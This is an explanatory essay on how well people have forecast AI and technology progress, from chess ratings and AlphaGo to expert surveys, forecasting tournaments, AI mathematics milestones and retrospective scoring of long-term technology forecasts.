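*The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984) put the best chess programs at just above 1600 in August 1974 and around 1850 in August 1978, and a machine called Belle at 2203 in September 1983. That is a gain of about 603 points in 9.1 years, or 66 a year. Bobby Fischer had retired as world champion with a rating of 2780, and Garry Kasparov's best was about 2900 on the same American scale. Belle was 697 points short of Kasparov's figure, so at 66 points a year a machine would reach it 10.5 years later, in early 1994. The table repeats the calculation with less and with more data,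 always starting from 1600 in 1974. Deep Thought's rating comes from its designers.

| Latest rating used | Gain per year | Reaches 2780 | Reaches 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850, Chess 4.7, August 1978 | 62 points | 1993 | 1995 |
| 2203, Belle, September 1983 | 66 points | 1992 | 1994 |
| 2552, Deep Thought, summer 1990 | 60 points | 1994 | 1996 |

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a successor to Deep Thought, beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Every estimate in the table is within five years of that date, including the one based only on data available when Levy won his bet.

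Levy drew such a line himself in 1986, using ratings from 1967 to 1985, and got 1994. A Usenet discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), reports this along with a 1989 survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players. These are some of the forecasts people made:

| Forecast | Expected year | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | By 1967 | 30 years early |
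| Levy's trend line, 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Survey of 43 experts, 1989, median | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Levy's own answer in that survey | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Deep Thought's designers, 1990 | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The median expert's forecast was as accurate as the trend line's. The forecasters whose dates were too late by the most tended to give reasons about chess understanding. In 1989 Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, had predicted 2000. He pushed his date back because his program could not distinguish when an isolated passed pawn (one with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way) was a strength and when it was a burden, which he could usually tell at a glance. He was right about this weakness, but accounting for it made his forecast worse, because a program can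 misjudge some pawns and still win by searching further ahead. Levy's answer was twenty years later than the date his own trend line gave.

Chess champions also underestimated computers. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said "No way". Ten months later, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Yasser Seirawan, another grandmaster, admitted in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that he had expected Kasparov to beat Deep Blue easily in 1997.

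Deep Thought's designers extrapolated from speed instead of time, which worked less well. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), they explained that searching one player's move further ahead meant examining about six times as many positions and had added about 200 rating points. They planned a machine a thousand times faster, which would search almost four such moves further and play at about 3400. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, which by their rule should have added some 620 points and given it a rating of about 3200. A player with that rating should have scored about five out of six against Kasparov, but Deep Blue scored three and a half. Six games is a small sample, but Levy (1997) also placed Deep Blue only among the world's top four players, so extra speed probably added fewer points at that level.

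Simon and Toshinori Munakata gave more of the credit to knowledge. Deep Blue's speed had doubled since it lost to Kasparov in 1996, which let it see less than one move further ahead, yet grandmasters noticed a great change in its play. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, gave most weight to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Both explanations can be right, since Simon and Munakata were explaining one year's improvement and Moravec several decades'. Either way, Deep Blue did not choose its moves as Kasparov did, and its designers had written that its predecessor, Deep Thought, "reaches the same ends by different means".

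The 1997 date for computers surpassing the best human at chess depends on counting one short match against a purpose-built machine. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* uses Swedish ratings, in which the best program did not pass the best human until 2006. By that measure, the 1989 survey's mean answer, 2005, was only about a year early, and the trend line was about twelve years early.

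### Go, from a hundred years to ten

After Kasparov's defeat, people who thought chess had been too easy a test turned to Go, in which two players surround territory with stones on a 19-by-19 grid. In July 1997 the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, maybe longer. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months.

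He had good reasons to think that Deep Blue's method would fail. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a chess player fewer than 40. With the usual shortcuts, each further move multiplies the work by about 16 in Go and 6 in chess, so a computer a billion times faster could search more than eleven moves further in chess but only seven or eight in Go. Positions are also harder to evaluate in Go. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by adding up the pieces, but a Go stone's value depends on the stones around it, often including some far across the board.

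Go programs began to improve quickly in 2006, when Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays the game to the end many times from the current position, with quick, partly random moves, and counts how often each first move leads to a win. It then spends more time on the moves that are doing well. This gave programmers a way to judge a position without specifying what makes it good.

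In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one dan, a grade of playing strength, each year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. That spring Coulom gave Wired magazine a similar estimate, "maybe ten years", but added that he didn't like making predictions.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Lee had expected to lose at most one game. He had studied AlphaGo's games against Fan, but the program had improved since then.

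### Learned evaluation, the missing ingredient

AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. David Silver and colleagues described it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They trained one network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. They then improved this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used similar self-play games to train a second network to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

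During a game, the first network picked out moves worth examining. To score a position that the search reached, AlphaGo combined two estimates:

value = ½v + ½z

Here v is the second network's estimate, and z is the result of playing the game out quickly from that position. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

Dreyfus was partly right about what Go demands, because picking out promising moves is very close to what he called zeroing in. He was wrong that a digital computer could not do it. Training found useful values for the network's parameters, so nobody had to define a good shape or a stone in danger, and the circle of definitions that Dreyfus described never arose. The mistaken premise about chess was that strong play needs human-like insight, whereas the one about Go was that machines could not acquire anything like it.

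Forecasters could not have predicted AlphaGo's strength from the trend of one dan a year, because that trend came from programs that judged positions mainly by playing them out. Even on a single machine, AlphaGo was nearly 1,000 points stronger than Coulom's program on the scale that Silver and colleagues used. Against Lee it ran on well over a thousand processors, far more than earlier Go programmers could usually afford. The chess trend had held because programmers kept improving the same basic combination of search and evaluation until it was good enough.

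Some signs had appeared in advance. Deep Thought's designers had already used 900 master games to set the 120 or so weights in its evaluation, which was a small version of the same idea. Neural networks had transformed image recognition in 2012. In December 2014, researchers including Silver reported that a network could predict expert Go moves 55% of the time and, without any search, match a program that simulated millions of positions per move. A forecaster who read that paper had good reason to shorten the ten years Coulom had suggested seven months earlier.

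### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Chess and Go are famous cases, so they may not be typical of AI predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at a larger set in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started with 257 public predictions made between 1950 and 2012, which assistants had gathered from books, articles and the internet. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI as capable as a person. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. (Few of the predictors stated probabilities, as respondents to later surveys did.)

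More than a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like newer ones. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Their most quoted result was that the 62 predictions by experts were indistinguishable from the 33 by non-experts.

That comparison was based on an error, as Armstrong and Sotala later agreed. In 2016 Katja Grace noticed that the published data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. When Grace and her colleagues sorted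 the predictors by occupation, people working specifically on human-level AI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did.

The cluster remains at around twenty years after the correction, but it is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it looks. People who expect human-level AI in two centuries, or never, have little reason to publish a date, so published predictions will include too many near dates. The dates that had passed by 2012 were wrong, as Simon's were. The remaining predictions could not yet be checked, so the study could show only how much people disagreed.

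## Numerical forecasts of AI progress, 2016 to 2026

Armstrong and Sotala had to convert loosely worded predictions into single years. From 2016, other researchers asked experts directly for probabilities and dates, so that anyone could later compare the answers with events. Over the next ten years, experts mostly underestimated AI progress in mathematics and coding, and often overestimated it in robotics and everyday use.

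### How an opinion becomes a date

Katja Grace, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's data, has led three large surveys of researchers who publish at AI conferences. For the first, in 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked each respondent for three points on a curve. Some people said how many years would pass before a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

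F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the milestone will be feasible by year t, and n is the number of people. The reported date is the year in which the average, F, reaches 50%, which can differ from what most respondents expect. If three people put the chance for 2030 at 90%, 40% and 35%, the average is 55%, so the reported date falls before 2030 even though two of the three expect the milestone to take longer.

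Small changes in a question's wording shift these dates by many years. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The two versions are logically equivalent, and the team averages the results because nobody knows which is more accurate.

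Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. One possible reason they weren't is that respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before estimating when all occupations would be automated.

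| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. That 13-year shift, apparently a strong reaction to new evidence, was smaller than the gap between answers to the two versions of the question in 2023. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it to take 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

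A forecast also needs a resolution rule, which states in advance what counts as the event, and that rule can fail. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its list of rated risks, so nobody can score the forecast.

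### Which milestones came early and which came late

Grace and her colleagues asked in 2016 about 32 narrower milestones. In the later rounds, "feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. Public demonstrations are therefore an imperfect test, because a laboratory may be able to reach a milestone but choose not to. The dates in this table come from the 2016 medians, and the outcomes come from well-known demonstrations.

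| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About on time |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in 2020 | 5 years early |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | 3 years early |
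| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so in 2022 and 2023 | 3 years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025, when the best student had scored 90 | 25 years early |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, with other inputs | Not shown by 2022 |
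| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could | Late |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robots | 2024 | No robot could | Late |

These eight are not a random sample of the 32, and several are judgment calls. AlphaStar, for example, came close to the StarCraft milestone years before the forecast date, and DeepMind then moved on to other work. But the respondents' accuracy varied by subject, with forecasts that were roughly right for games, somewhat too late for text and code, far too late for mathematics and too early for robots.

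The later surveys corrected little of this at first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2022 and 2023 results, compared 18 tasks with the 2016 answers and found that 15 of the dates had moved later. Part of that shift comes from the survey's design, because the team kept tasks on the list even if AI had already done them, and respondents in 2023 could not give a past date such as 2019.

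Respondents in 2023 thought 33 of 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They gave AI an even chance of being able to build a payment website from scratch without help by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model. Coding agents could do both by 2026. Respondents again put mathematics among the most distant tasks. They expected AI to routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals in 22 years, down from 43 in the 2016 survey, and to solve a famous open problem in 27 years. By late 2026 AI was regularly proving publishable theorems, although people still usually chose the problems.

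### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike surveys, which don't penalise wrong answers, forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. Their questions have fixed dates and resolution rules. The largest tournament on threats to humanity ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which organised it, counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among the 169 participants. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other.

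By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
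| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is a two-day contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question alone, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

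If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They were far from independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. Both groups in effect made one large mistake about how fast language models would improve, and the superforecasters' mistake was larger.

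Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters about both technologies, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Their better result on AI may therefore be due as much to a general expectation of fast progress as to their knowledge of AI.

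Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the third percentile.

Individual participants did no better than simple formulas that assumed no change or continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, since one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change formula, but they did not beat the trend formula. A median also cannot remove an error that nearly everyone makes, as happened with the AI forecasts.

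The institute found no link between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts, though it had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whom to trust about the long term. These results therefore do not explain why superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%.

### Forecasts one year ahead

The newsletter AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers with a few years' experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task by 2030, so they were much more impatient than the conference researchers. These are their median forecasts and the results:

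| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
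| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but they were easier than they look because OpenAI had already announced that its o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on the software test, and many respondents knew this when they answered. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, which weakens the idea that people who believe in fast AI progress forecast it more accurately.

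Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Many forecasters doubled or tripled the starting figure, based on past growth, but that figure was several months old. Epoch AI puts the true value at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew 4.8 times. Extrapolating the past trend had worked for chess ratings, but revenue growth sped up.

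### The expert panel, 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which began with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

In a late-2025 survey, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is weak evidence of five years' progress in a few weeks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. With so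 few problems, the score could easily be ten points too high or too low.

The other case concerned METR, a group that measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In April 2026 the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while responses were still coming in, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

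The panel's longer forecasts have also moved, though less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance in 2040 over nine months, while the public barely changed its view. The median expert gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable price, arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts put the chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. An even chance overall requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is reached around 2057.

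The answer to the AGI question depends on whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Such rules are useful when no suitable measurement exists, but people easily misread the answers. The institute had earlier asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics objected.

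### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters had considered such an event several times, under different rules:

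| Forecast | What would count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2023 | AI solves a long-standing problem of this kind | Even odds in 27 years, or 2050 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, question opened in 2024 | AI solves one independently, and a journal publishes it | Median of December 2035 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

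Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had only 17 forecasters and stays open until a journal publishes a proof that an AI found on its own. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa on the same site, set a deadline of July 2025. Its 73 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and no AI had solved one by then.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) explains why the panel disagreed. People with high forecasts pointed to the olympiad gold medals, computers' ability to check proofs, and DeepMind's hopes of solving a different one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. People with low forecasts replied that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas the Millennium problems need new concepts. One cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was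 still "very far away" from contributing anything serious to them.

Several experts also argued from the past rate of one solution in 25 years. That rate implies a chance of about 9% that anyone would solve another problem by the end of 2027, and 19% by the end of 2030, almost the same as the median expert's 10% and 20%. The median expert therefore made little allowance for AI speeding up mathematics.

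Some low forecasts may reflect the Clay institute's waiting period for prizes. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several forecasters thought this made 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI could do. If a resolution rule counts only the award, a proof published in November 2026 cannot meet it before late 2028. Low forecasts from these forecasters are therefore weak evidence of how they judged AI's ability to do the mathematics.

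The other technical argument for low forecasts was that models solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra had since scored 97.6% on a revised version. The sceptics' description of the models was correct in 2025 but out of date within fourteen months.

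Models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. A forecast made in March that no model would pass 90% that year would be wrong if the adapted setup counted, but so far right if only the standard one did.

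### Where forecasters expected too much

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they do. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis. Radiologists also talk to patients and doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility. Hinton's forecast about reading scans was too early, and he was also wrong to generalize from that one task to the whole profession.

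Driverless cars followed a similar course. In October 2016, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019, he said a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Neither happened. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but five years later it served only a few American cities. The researchers of 2016 expected a longer wait, giving AI an even chance of outperforming truck drivers by 2027. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless cars to take over almost completely, but one city and one regulation at a time.

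Forecasts of AI's economic effects, such as growth or job losses, are harder to score because most run to 2030 or later. One good test is a randomized trial that METR published in July 2025, in which sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI tools. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by 39%, AI researchers 38%, and the programmers themselves 24%. All three groups got the direction wrong, as tasks took 19% longer with AI. The trial was small, its programmers knew their projects unusually well, and the tools were those of early 2025.

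A more recent test suggests that benchmarks still overstate what the models can do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

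Tier 4 and the olympiad have answers that someone can mark right or wrong, which makes them easy to train for and score. Epoch AI's research tasks and most office work lack such answers. A forecaster who projects benchmark scores should therefore expect to predict future benchmark results more accurately than AI's ability to do the work of a profession.

### Is a proof that P ≠ NP near?

Another of the Clay institute's seven problems is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Problems with quickly checkable solutions form the class NP, and those that can be solved quickly form the class P. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems, such as finding the best route through many cities, will always take too long in the worst case. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta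 Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*.

After a run of AI results in his field, the leading complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November 2026 that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof that P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to a proof. He stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

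Fortnow has solid reasons for caution. Since the 1970s theorists have proved that several broad families of argument cannot settle the question, and Aaronson helped to find one of these barriers in 2008. But like Rutherford's energy balance, these results rule out the known methods without showing that no other exists, and an AI or a person might suddenly find one. Aaronson can point to ten years in which experts kept underestimating AI in mathematics, but success on other problems, even the Riemann hypothesis, does not show how hard this one is.

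Neither has given a probability. Fortnow's statement is easier to refute, because a single proof would be enough, whereas "not far" sets no deadline. Their disagreement could be scored if each stated the chance that Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, will have accepted such a proof by the end of 2030.

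## Accuracy in whole samples of technology forecasts

People remember the predictions of Newcomb, Rutherford and Simon largely because of how they turned out. Such cases show how experts reason, but measuring how often experts are right requires collecting forecasts without regard to their outcomes and scoring them all.

### What a book of bad predictions leaves out

Suppose scientists dismiss 200 proposed technologies and are right about 180 of them. An author then collects the 20 mistakes in a book. Readers see nothing but failure, although the scientists were wrong only 10% of the time. If they had been wrong about 100 of the 200, the author could have printed the same 20, so the book gives no information about the error rate. Correct dismissals seldom get quoted again because nothing happens to remind anyone of them. (Even 90% would be unimpressive if most of the 180 were perpetual-motion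 machines.)

Selection can also make forecasters look better than they are. If 1,000 people each make five predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, about 31 people will get all five right by luck. Later writers can cite those 31 for their foresight and leave out the other 969.

The same person can appear in both kinds of collection. Scientific American's *Use It Better*, a list of the worst technology predictions, includes Bill Gates's 2004 statement that spam would be solved in two years and his Microsoft colleague Nathan Myhrvold's 1997 statement that Apple was "already dead". But the programmer Dan Luu, who has graded many forecasters, credits both men and other early Microsoft leaders with "uncanny accuracy" about where computing was going.

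Such lists also have little to do with feasibility. Nine of the magazine's twenty predictions are about Apple's prospects, and most of the others are about whether people would want a product that already worked.

### Quotations that changed in the retelling

The magazine's list includes a 1943 prediction attributed to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". Nobody has found a record of him saying this. The quote is probably a distortion of a speech that his son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to IBM's shareholders in 1953. He said the company had shown its plans for one machine, the IBM 701, to about 20 possible customers, hoping for five orders, and had received 18.

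In 1879 William Preece of the British Post Office told a parliamentary committee that he thought reports of the telephone's use in America were a little exaggerated, and that Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys and things of that kind". A less cautious version, dated 1876, has him saying that the Americans needed the telephone but the British had plenty of messenger boys. Preece had a telephone in his own office, and his remarks to the committee were about demand.

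The best-known line attributed to Gates, that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody, appears to be made up, like Kelvin's sentence about flying machines. Scientific American reports that there is no evidence for it and Gates denies it. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites Ken Olsen, who founded the computer company DEC, as a famous doubter of computers. He did say in 1977 that nobody had a reason to want a computer at home, but he later explained that he had meant a central computer that ran the house.

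Some of the quotations are genuine. Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, predicted in a 1995 column that the internet would collapse the following year. He later blended a copy of the column and drank it in front of a conference audience.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel assess the whole list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, which required an average rating of 2 or better.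 A rating of 3 meant "not yet", so some of the others may still come true.

The panel gave its best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. It gave its worst to those of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright suggested that forecasts about computing did better because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. The economist John Kay notes that the forecasters overestimated change in materials, transport, medicine and daily life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

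Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. This could mean only that they thought most of the innovations had a good chance, but Muehlhauser found a clue in their separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They would bet on these at odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83% likely. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

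### Whether longer forecasts do worse

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts from many publications. Of nine features examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team had checked 310 forecasts and extended the work to 1,055 in 2012, with similar results.

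The team counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, if a forecast made in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 or 39% of forecasts for periods of up to ten years were right, but only 14% of those for longer periods were.

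A second study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), contradicts this. It used the same rule to check 435 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports by the United Nations, NASA and others. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology, and 35% were right. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones.

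The scoring rule helps explain why the rate stayed level. It allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a thirty-year one, so longer forecasts are easier to get right by chance. The success rate can therefore stay level even if errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. Thirty-year forecasts are less useful for predicting the decade in which a technology will arrive than these percentages suggest.

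Kott and Perconti obtained a much higher score with a different rule. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements they felt able to judge on a scale from 0 to 1. A technology counted as having arrived if by 2020 anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or put one into service, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

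Much of the gap between 0.76 and 14% comes from how forecasts were selected and scored. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements, gave partial credit, accepted technologies that arrived well before 2020 and did not ask whether armies had widely adopted them. In the other direction, they treated claims that something was possible if research went well as flat predictions, which made some forecasters look bolder than they were. By another of their measures, 89% of the statements were right because they pointed to an area that had made progress and was still attracting research money, a standard that a forecast of fusion power would have met for most of the past seventy years.

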